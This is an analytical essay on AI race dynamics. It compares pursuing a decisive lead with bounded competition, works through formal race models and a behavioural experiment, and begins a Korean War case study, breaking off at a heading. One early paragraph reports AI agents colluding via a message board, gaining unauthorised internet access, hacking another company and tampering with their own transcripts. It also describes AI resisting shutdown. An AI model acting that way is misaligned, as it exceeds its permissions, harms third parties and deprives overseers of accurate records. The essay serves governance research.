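# Decisive leads and limited competition in AI development: effects on safety and the lessons of past conflicts

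## Two ways to compete in AI and how each could affect safety

Companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and states, above all the United States and China, compete for the military and economic power they expect from it. A competitor can try to win a lead so large that no rival could resist it, or it can compete while accepting limits on its aims, speed or methods. The choice matters for safety because haste could leave people unable to control the systems they build, and fear of a rival's AI could lead to war. But a lead might also give its holder the time or power to prevent both, so it is still unclear which strategy is safer.

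### The technology in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it could be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or field mice. Forecasts of when either will arrive differ widely, partly because people define the terms differently. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, predicted in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and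 more cheaply than people.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1966 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines than itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how software alone could cause one. AI systems take over research and development (R&D) tasks, which in effect enlarges the research workforce. The larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it further. Whether progress speeds up depends on r, the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress fades. If r equals 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is above 1, it accelerates.

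Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation, and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Both conditions are far from certain, because experiments need computing power, some research tasks may resist automation, and a single training run can last three months or more. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes the stronger objection that learning from experiment takes time that no amount of intelligence can remove.

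Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Even a system that is not hostile could pursue a goal its designers did not intend ("misalignment") and resist shutdown because it would prevent the system from pursuing that goal. No such loss has occurred on a catastrophic scale, but some elements of it have appeared. Chan and colleagues point to an incident in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents were supposed to work on cyber evaluations in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

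### A decisive lead

The standard term for the first strategy's goal, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of his chapter on the subject, defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". "Decisive lead" means the same thing. A company with the best model of the month, or a state whose laboratories are half a year ahead, has only an ordinary lead, which is not enough to dictate anything to its rivals.

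An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. According to Grace's summary, leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI progress became ten times faster, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at today's pace. The follower might still be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence, even if its own progress later accelerated in the same way. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

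There are good reasons to doubt that this would happen. In a reply printed with Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That multiple looks dated because AI companies now have far larger budgets, but the point about diffusion still holds. Drexel (2026) notes in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that Chinese laboratories tend to trail American ones by only months. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that to give a country military dominance over a nuclear power, superintelligence would have to undermine the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. No one knows whether any AI could do that,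 and a government would have to decide how to act before it knew.

### Bounded competition

The second strategy has no established name, but it can be called "bounded competition". The parties accept limits, agreed or self-imposed, on their aims, pace or means, though they may still want badly to win.

A state that limits its aims does not try to dominate its rival. It might compete for markets, military strength or influence over technical standards while renouncing any attempt to disarm the rival or overthrow its government. This limit is hard to verify, because the rival can see data centres and new models but has to guess what they are for.

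Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities grow so that safety work can catch up. Chan and colleagues suggest, among other options, a cap on how far capabilities may increase within a given period and procedures for pausing particular automated research workloads. Under a common rule, which binds every competitor at once, nobody loses ground by obeying. Each party needs some way to verify that the others comply. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly drafted rule to slow every company except a favoured one.

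Limits on means prohibit particular methods, such as sabotaging a rival's AI programme or giving AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons. They are attractive because enemies can both want them. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, reasons that neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI, just as each would on the whole prefer the other's nuclear arsenal to be secure. But such limits may not slow AI development. Two states could keep AI out of their nuclear command systems and still build superintelligence as fast as they can.

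### How racing could make AI more dangerous

A race is a competition in which each side speeds up mainly because it fears the other will arrive first. The most direct danger is that a competitor in a hurry has less time to find out whether its system is safe, since building AGI without regard for safety is, as Rendall and colleagues put it, faster and easier than building it safely. Brundage found signs of this in companies' own documents. In 2025, external testing before a release typically lasted a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. He allowed that better testing procedures explain part of the change, but thought they could not explain all of it, because companies still released models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

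Racing also diverts money, computing power and skilled staff from safety to capability. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a formal model in which danger can rise with more teams or with greater enmity, defined as how much worse a team finds a rival's victory than its own. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each reserved the right in their policies to relax their safeguards if competitors did so.

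Secrecy can also make competition less safe. A competitor that hides its work from rivals also hides it from outside researchers and the public, who might otherwise notice a problem. Rivals that cannot see the work may overestimate it, and *Information Hazards in AI Races* points out that a competitor that overestimates its rival's technology may invest too much in capability and so raise the risk for everyone. However, openness does not always reduce the risk. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that sharing source code and scientific results could make the race closer by helping followers catch up, while sharing safety methods would do more good than harm.

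Rivals in a race are also less likely to cooperate on safety, even when they would lose little by it. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. An equivalent method for keeping AI under control would be worth sharing for the same reason, but a government that regards every technical exchange as a loss might withhold it.

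Finally, a state that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive lead may attack first, perhaps with a cyber operation or a strike on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that some leaders would consider preventive action against a rival on the way to a "strategic monopoly" on power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either nuclear power starting a war over what looks like harmless computing, and note that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They are less confident if an intelligence explosion is visibly under way. The danger depends on what leaders believe, so it could exist even if a decisive lead were technically impossible.

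Kreps argues that moving quickly to AGI could be safer than moving slowly, because the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. AGI itself might then help governments foresee how a crisis would escalate. Her argument assumes that governments can observe one another's progress through published evaluations, computing use and similar indicators, which is a lot to assume in a race. If rivals hide their work as they speed up, the period of uncertainty may be shorter, but states will know even less about each other during it.

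### How a lead could make AI safer

The case for a lead also begins with time. If two competitors are level, neither can stop to fix a problem without falling behind. A competitor that is a year ahead can spend some of that year on safety and still finish first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and an advocate of an American lead, called this the ability to "cash in" parts of the lead. This is the most plausible argument for getting ahead because it requires only an ordinary lead. But it also requires the leader to recognise when to slow down, and to do so while investors or generals urge it on. A leader that got ahead by neglecting safety may need its whole lead to make up for the neglect.

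A lead could also reduce the number of actors whose caution matters. When many groups can build a dangerous system, the least careful of them may determine the outcome, even if all the others hold back. Persuading two governments to be careful is easier than persuading twenty companies. This benefit lasts only while the followers remain behind. Concentration is also dangerous because a single holder of superintelligence would face few checks on its power at home or abroad.

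A state with a decisive lead could impose safety rules on everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the hope that the winner would forcibly stop all other AI programmes, promise not to interfere in other states' affairs, share the peaceful benefits and enforce non-proliferation. If this worked, it would completely solve the coordination problem. But it assumes that the winner controls its own AI. Otherwise, the AI would benefit from the lead instead of the state. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) objects that advanced systems will probably have their own goals, in which case the strategy may be flawed from the start.

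The effect on safety therefore depends on the size of the lead. A lead of a few months could give the leader time for safety work without threatening anyone's survival. Only a decisive lead gives the leader the power to impose rules, but rivals also have the most reason to prevent such a lead by force.

### Limited aims, overreach and the security dilemma

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, distinguished wars that aim to overthrow the enemy from wars for a limited gain, such as a strip of territory. He also observed that an attacker usually weakens as it advances, because it must guard longer supply lines and hold more ground while the defender gathers help. The culminating point is the moment after which advancing further leaves the attacker worse off. Overreach means pursuing aims beyond what one's strength can secure, which puts earlier gains at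 risk. A state with limited aims can still frighten its neighbours, though. In a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe and provoke them to respond. Kreps thinks that AI makes the dilemma worse, because progress lies in code, data and private computing clusters, which outsiders can't count as they would missiles. A rival may be unable to tell a government that wants a lead purely for defence from one that wants to rule.

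### Companies and states

Much of the debate conflates competition between companies with competition between states. Companies compete for customers, investment and staff, and a company that loses can usually merge, specialise or try again. States compete for security, and their leaders may believe that defeat would be permanent. Private firms do most frontier AI development, and their schedules may not suit any government.

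A limit on competition between companies may not limit competition between countries, or the reverse. If one laboratory pauses, its competitors and every foreign programme can continue. An agreement between the United States and China binds an American company only once American law or a contract requires the company to comply. A government can impose a common rule on all the companies in its territory and punish those that break it, but no authority can do this to the two governments, so an agreement between them has to depend on verification, the threat of retaliation or each side's own interest in keeping it.

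A company's lead also becomes a national lead only if the state can use the technology and the company can prevent its theft. Brundage, citing research by the RAND Corporation, judged in 2025 that frontier companies were years from reliable defence against sophisticated state attackers. A country could therefore take on all the burdens of a race and still share the benefits with a rival that stole the technology.

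### The cases

Formal models and an experiment test whether competition leads to cutting corners, and whether a common speed limit removes the incentive. The Korean War shows what happened when a side that had achieved its first aim pursued a larger one, and Germany's 1917 submarine campaign shows what happened when a country staked a war on one weapon it expected to be decisive. The American atomic monopoly shows how long a great technological lead lasted and what the United States could do with it. The wartime bomb project and the later "missile gap" show how states came to race against rivals they had misjudged. Three arms treaties provide evidence on whether enemies can keep limits, and how much depends on verification.

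The remaining cases concern AI directly. The proposals for an American lead test whether its advocates can explain how to win one safely and what to do with it afterwards. The talks between the United States and China test whether the two governments will accept any limits, and the laboratories' conduct in 2026 tests whether companies slow down when their own systems alarm them. The military cases apply to AI only to the extent that the two kinds of competition are alike, and nothing in the Korean or Atlantic cases closely resembles a machine that might escape its owner's control.

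## Models of a race and of a common speed limit

A formal model reduces a race to a few quantities, which researchers use to work out what self-interested competitors would do. Such models can show what must be true for a lead or a common speed limit to make the competition safer, but they cannot predict how a particular company or government will behave. All the models below assume a trade-off between safety and speed.

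### How a lead buys safety

Armstrong and colleagues imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team that goes from no precautions to complete safety therefore needs one more unit of capability to keep the same score.

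Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

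Suppose that there are two teams, that both know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. How careful the leader can afford to be depends on what the follower would do in response. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, because it has to make up the whole gap by cutting precautions. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat instead, it gets (1 − e)s, which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what the leader's success is worth to the follower. Overtaking pays when

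s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or more simply, s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/e, the lead divided by enmity, and still win. If it went higher, the follower would undercut it. Safety cannot exceed 1, so a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity takes every precaution.

If enmity is 0.8 and the lead is only 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 75 percent. To win, the follower would have to drop its own safety to 0.05, for an expected payoff of 0.05. It gets the same payoff (0.2 × 0.25) by letting the leader win, so it gains nothing by cutting safety further. With a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the risk falls to 25 percent. With a lead of 0.8, the risk falls to zero.

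Lower enmity has the same effect as a larger lead. If enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the leader with the small lead can double its safety to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs", but the same formula could also be used to justify seeking a large lead, since doubling the lead raises safety as much as halving the enmity. This model alone gives no reason to prefer bounded competition to a large lead.

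The model assigns capabilities at random before the teams make any choices, so it does not show that trying to gain a lead is safe. A government that tries to double its lead may also frighten its rival, and if enmity doubles too, the leader is no safer than before. The lead only has to be large compared with how much precautions slow the leader down, not decisive in Bostrom's sense. Safety methods that slow the leader less would therefore help it just as a longer lead would.

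Companies might reduce enmity by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the race model a promise that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad, because the loser also values some of what the donations pay for. Suppose the firms in the example above, with an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, pledge half the prize to good causes, and consider that money going to the causes only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity falls to about 0.44, and the risk falls from 75 to 55 percent. The firms would have to trust the winner to pay when it might be powerful enough to refuse.

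Extra competitors usually increase the risk of disaster. If enmity is 1 and capabilities vary at random between 0 and 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average disaster risk of about 42 percent for two teams that know each other's capabilities, and 67 percent for five. The best two teams out of five tend to be closer together than two teams alone, so the leader has less room for caution.

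### Laggards that gamble

In that model the follower knows that it will lose, so it has no reason to gamble, but a real follower might get lucky. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study two states that learn about a dangerous technology over many periods. In each period a state can wait or deploy. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or, once it knows enough, a weaker version that it understands better. A state that deploys the weaker version is less likely to win but also less likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the highest level of knowledge the technology always works and is perfectly safe, which gives both states a reason to wait.

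Whether a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one depends on enmity and on how good the laggard's technology already is. The laggard waits if enmity is moderate or if it has little chance of winning with its current technology, and the risk then rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance, it immediately deploys the most advanced version it can build, despite the risk. A laggard that caught up could get the same performance from a version it understood better. In one of Stafford and colleagues' illustrations, catching up lowers the risk of disaster in a single attempt from 11 percent to 1 percent. The leader may also hurry, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

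A wider lead makes the race safer if it leaves the rival with no hope of winning, but a lead that leaves a hostile rival desperate and still capable of winning can be worse than a tie. Chinese laboratories a few months behind American ones would probably still be capable of winning, so whether the American lead made the race safer would depend on how much the Chinese government feared an American victory.

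Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make the race riskier. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent the laggard holds back, and above 20 percent both states avoid that version until they have fully mastered the technology. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore increase the danger, because both states would start using a version they had been avoiding. Further improvements would then reduce the danger, since both states would already be using it. Where the model has several equilibria (combinations of strategies from which neither state wants to depart), the results describe the one with the lowest risk.

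### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues find that, in many cases, rival teams behave less safely when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows either capability. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both teams know both. Teams that discover they are nearly level cut their precautions to get ahead.

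The result can change when enmity is lower and capability matters less. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the same formulas give a risk of 67 percent when every team knows all the teams' capabilities and 78 percent when each team knows only its own. The risk is still lowest, at 50 percent, when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, though a government would probably struggle to bring that about.

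The case against information also depends on the extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Information about rivals then has opposing effects, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close.

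*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier draft by the same researchers, shows that public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. When the race is moderately decisive, public knowledge is often safer. Luck then matters more and cutting corners improves a competitor's chances less, so competitors that know they are far apart put more effort into safety, while those that don't know their position keep taking risks. Believing that leads are decisive may thus be dangerous even if the belief is false, because a government that expects a few months' advantage in AI to settle everything will act as though the race were decisive.

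The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The risk rises if the losers' systems are dangerous too. Losers are often weaker competitors, which take fewer safety precautions, and every competitor is tempted to leave safety work to the others.

### Why companies hurry when they share the danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, holds safety effort constant and examines speed. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, which always gets 5 percent. Each laboratory chooses once, for the whole period, how much to give to capability research.

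A catastrophe at any one laboratory would destroy the value of all three, so they share the hazard. The hazard comes from using a model of a given capability, which is dangerous for as long as the use lasts, and from training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both dangers. In the calibration, a year of safety research lowers the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be.

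Delay therefore adds hazard because the laboratories spend longer with models that are already dangerous, but it also reduces hazard because they know more about safety when they reach the stronger ones. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one extra month "the value of a month". At racing speed this value is 8.3 percent, a reduction of 0.083 in the cumulative hazard.

A racing laboratory refuses this apparently good bargain because it demands a reduction of 8.3 percent before it will accept a month's delay. Most of that, about 7.5 points, comes from the contest for commercial leadership. A laboratory with a one-year head start over two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level. Another 0.5 points are added because the laboratory bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The rest reflects its preference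 for earlier profits, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month.

A common rule makes all three laboratories move at the same speed. One of them still wins the prize at any speed, so winning it is no longer a reason to hurry. The industry also takes the whole hazard into account. The only remaining reason to hurry is the preference for early profits, and a month's delay is worth accepting if it lowers the hazard by as little as 0.25 percent. The table gives the results when development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

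| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75.0% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

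The 69-month rule is close to a ban on capability research. Takeoff still finishes in under six years because computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the laboratories do. By the end, computing power would be almost 3,000 times its starting level, so 0.06 percent of it would exceed the entire initial stock. Investors might not pay for such growth if the models had almost stopped improving. The rule with a maximum delay of 12 months is easier to imagine as policy, but it leaves a 47 percent risk.

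Gan also measures how much of the danger comes from the contest. If speed stopped affecting who won, the risk would fall to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory first had to bear the whole hazard from its own research while the contest went on, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest would then close the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because each incentive strengthens the other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger it adds gives too much weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

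When Gan recalibrates the model so that racing carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. The value of a month at racing speed drops to 1.7 percent, and the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average. In this milder case, the common rule still removes most of the risk, but the contest is no longer the main reason for the rule.

### Partial measures

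Restraint by one laboratory reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If the laboratory cuts capability research to the 0.06 percent that the rule would require, its two rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. A milder cut, to 10 percent, leaves the risk at 68 percent. If the numbers are anywhere near right, one company's decision would still greatly reduce the risk in absolute terms, but the company would probably lose the prize.

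A speed limit would still be needed even if laboratories did more safety research. If every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, racing would carry a risk of 53.6 percent, and a common speed limit would lower it to 4.1 percent. The racing laboratories would lose part of the benefit of the safety research by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. For the same reason, Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed under the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that sets no speed limit.

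Openness could in principle have the same effect as a rule. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its research, so all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, laboratories publish late and omit a good deal. Publication also informs foreign rivals, an effect the model does not include.

The inputs to these results are judgements rather than estimates. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research, then calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The finding that the contest is strong therefore follows largely from this assumption. The method also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8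 percent or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because then no contest, however strong, makes a 50 percent share an equilibrium. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of only 5 to 10 percent, although those figures do not assume a takeoff at full speed.

### When companies slow down without a rule

In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to go slowly would fail because each laboratory would gain by speeding up once the others had slowed down. But the laboratories in that model choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they cannot react if a rival breaks its promise. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment and find that the firms can sometimes restrain each other.

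A speed of 0 is a pause and a speed of 1 is racing. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm moves above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk stays the same or grows as the leader moves further ahead of the threshold. A firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's rises. If both advance equally, both earn more.

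Two equally advanced firms are "pacing" when they advance together exactly as fast as the threshold. Suppose that racing together would make each firm's profits grow by 10 percent a year, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Pacing would then halve that growth, a loss of 5 percentage points a year. The firms do better by pacing only if the risk from racing is equivalent to a constant hazard of at least 5 percent a year.

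Two firms that both prefer pacing may still race if each expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on the hazard. When it is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, so two firms facing the same dangers and profits might race or pace depending on what each expects the other to do. An agreement, or even a credible public statement, could do the most good here because it would only need to change expectations. When the hazard is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because each firm does better by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

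Firms find it easier to keep to the pace of safety research if that research advances faster, if disaster is more likely, or if they care more about the distant future. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, the racing equilibrium can persist even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Under pacing, the firm that is behind still races. The hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so the lagging firm adds no danger by catching up, and it earns more as it does so. An outsider who sees it developing at full speed therefore can't conclude that pacing has failed. The leader may move some distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. When the firms are tied, they pause if they are a little above the threshold. If they are far enough above it, they race, because waiting for safety to catch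 up would take too long to be worth the lost profits.

Secrecy makes a common speed limit harder to sustain. In an extension of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them, and they bring neither profit nor risk until then. The longer this lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival notices and responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. This is a reason to require companies to disclose what their internal models can do.

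That recommendation seems to conflict with the finding that information can be dangerous, but the two models involve different uses of information. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how close the race is and then make a single choice, while Fudenberg and Koh let firms watch their rival and respond. Transparency is more useful to competitors that can slow down together and react to cheating than to those that can only decide how much safety to sacrifice.

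### An experiment on falling behind

Models describe what calculating competitors would do, but people may behave differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this online with pairs of participants playing rival technology companies. The experiment built on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who ignore safety move faster and save the cost of precautions but risk a setback themselves.

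In each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, 2.4 units against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of ending it. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Someone in the 60 percent group who played Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent chance.

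The researchers recruited 471 people, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 of them made from the second round onwards. The data supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Participants with a maximum risk of 90 percent behaved almost exactly like those with 60 percent (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations), and a separate test of people's appetite for risk did not predict who would play Unsafe. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this difference. A figure caption reports more Unsafe play at the higher risks, but the discussion and the signs of the regression coefficients indicate less.

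The opponent's last move was the strongest predictor in the main regressions. In the simpler version of the analysis, the odds that a participant would play Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent played Unsafe as after the opponent played Safe. In the fuller version, they were about 1.8 times as high for a participant who had just played Safe. This fits the common fear that one company's recklessness spreads to others, although the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the preregistered type of regression.

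The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis included each participant's first move. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.113. In the simpler version, there was no sign that falling behind encouraged Unsafe play, and the estimate pointed slightly the other way. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effect only after their registered hypotheses had failed, and they call the analysis exploratory. The result justifies little more than another experiment designed to test the effect.

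The experiment also had no comparison group that developed the same technology without a rival, so it can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. And the players endangered only themselves, whereas the worry about AI is that a company's haste endangers everyone.

### What the models cannot show

None of these models includes what the winner does with its power. Armstrong and colleagues count an AI that works as a success, even if its owner uses it to rule everyone else. Their enmity term reflects how much the rivals would mind, but the model omits everyone else's losses. Gan chooses the common rule that is best for the laboratories, and leaves out consumers and the people who would suffer in a catastrophe. The models therefore cannot be used to weigh a smaller risk of losing control of AI against a larger risk of domination by whoever controls it.

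These models also assume that safety improves with time. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. If safety researchers need access to the newest AI systems to make progress, a pause could also slow the threshold's rise. Gan's model relies just as heavily on the assumption. Without learning from safety research, a month's delay would only add a month of exposure, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories down. Game theory cannot determine how quickly safety research reduces danger, because that depends on the technology.

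Gan's figure of 5.8 percent for the common rule assumes that everybody obeys it. A real rule would need inspectors, penalties and some way to detect secret research, and each laboratory would still gain by breaking it unnoticed. If some laboratories did break it, the result might be closer to that of one laboratory showing restraint alone.

Finally, these models allow a competitor that falls behind to cut corners, speed up or give up, but not to steal the leader's technology, sabotage its data centres or start a war. The formula in which a larger lead always makes the leader safer holds only if the follower keeps to the first three options, and a state that expected to lose everything would have little reason to do so.

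## Korea, 1950 to 1953: pressing on after a victory

The race models leave out the possibility that a rival responds to an opponent's advance with war, as China did in Korea. In the autumn of 1950, the United States had nearly achieved its original aim in the Korean War. It then adopted a larger aim, and China entered the war against it. The war ended almost three years later, close to the line where it had begun.

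### From defence to unification

When Japan surrendered in 1945, American and Soviet forces divided Korea at the 38th parallel. A communist government took power in the North and an anti-communist one in the South. On 25 June 1950 the North invaded. The United States intervened under the authority of the United Nations (UN), at first only to drive the invaders back. By early August the North Koreans held the whole peninsula except a pocket around the port of Busan in the southeast.

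On 15 September General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean front. They recaptured Seoul, the southern capital, by the end of the month, and North Korean resistance below the parallel collapsed.

American officials had been considering a larger aim even before the landing. *The Korean War As History* (Stueck, 1998) reports that on 11 September President Harry Truman approved a policy paper that allowed MacArthur to occupy North Korea, provided there was no sign that Soviet or Chinese forces would enter in strength. The success at Inchon led Truman to act on this option because total victory suddenly looked easy. It also raised MacArthur's prestige so much that holding him back became politically risky. On 27 September Truman authorised him to cross the parallel.

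The decision also had a defensive rationale. Ovodenko (2007) explains in *(Mis)interpreting Threats* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, feared the North would invade again once the UN troops had gone home. They could therefore see unification as a way to secure the original aim. South Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel on 1 October and American troops on 7 October.

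### China's warnings

On 1 October China's premier and foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, said publicly that his country would not stand idle if "imperialism" invaded its neighbour. China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950) reported the speech in Hong Kong the next day. China and the United States had no direct diplomatic channel, so Zhou also called in the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, on the night of 2 to 3 October. In the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou says that China will act if American troops cross the parallel. Panikkar said that they might cross within 12 hours and that his government would need 18 to do anything useful, but Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

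On 5 October Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, passed the warning to American embassies with the qualification that China would not act if only South Koreans crossed the 38th parallel. It is doubtful that Zhou ever offered this exemption, since Kim (2018), in *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited*, found it in no Chinese document. But one State Department official, U. Alexis Johnson, recommended sending only South Korean troops north in case the threat was real.

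American officials had also heard why China might fight. On 29 September Kirk (1950), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, relayed a report from Panikkar that Chinese leaders believed American forces entering North Korea would go on to attack China and restore Chiang Kai-shek. The Communists had driven Chiang, the Nationalist leader, out to Taiwan a year earlier.

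### Why officials thought China was bluffing

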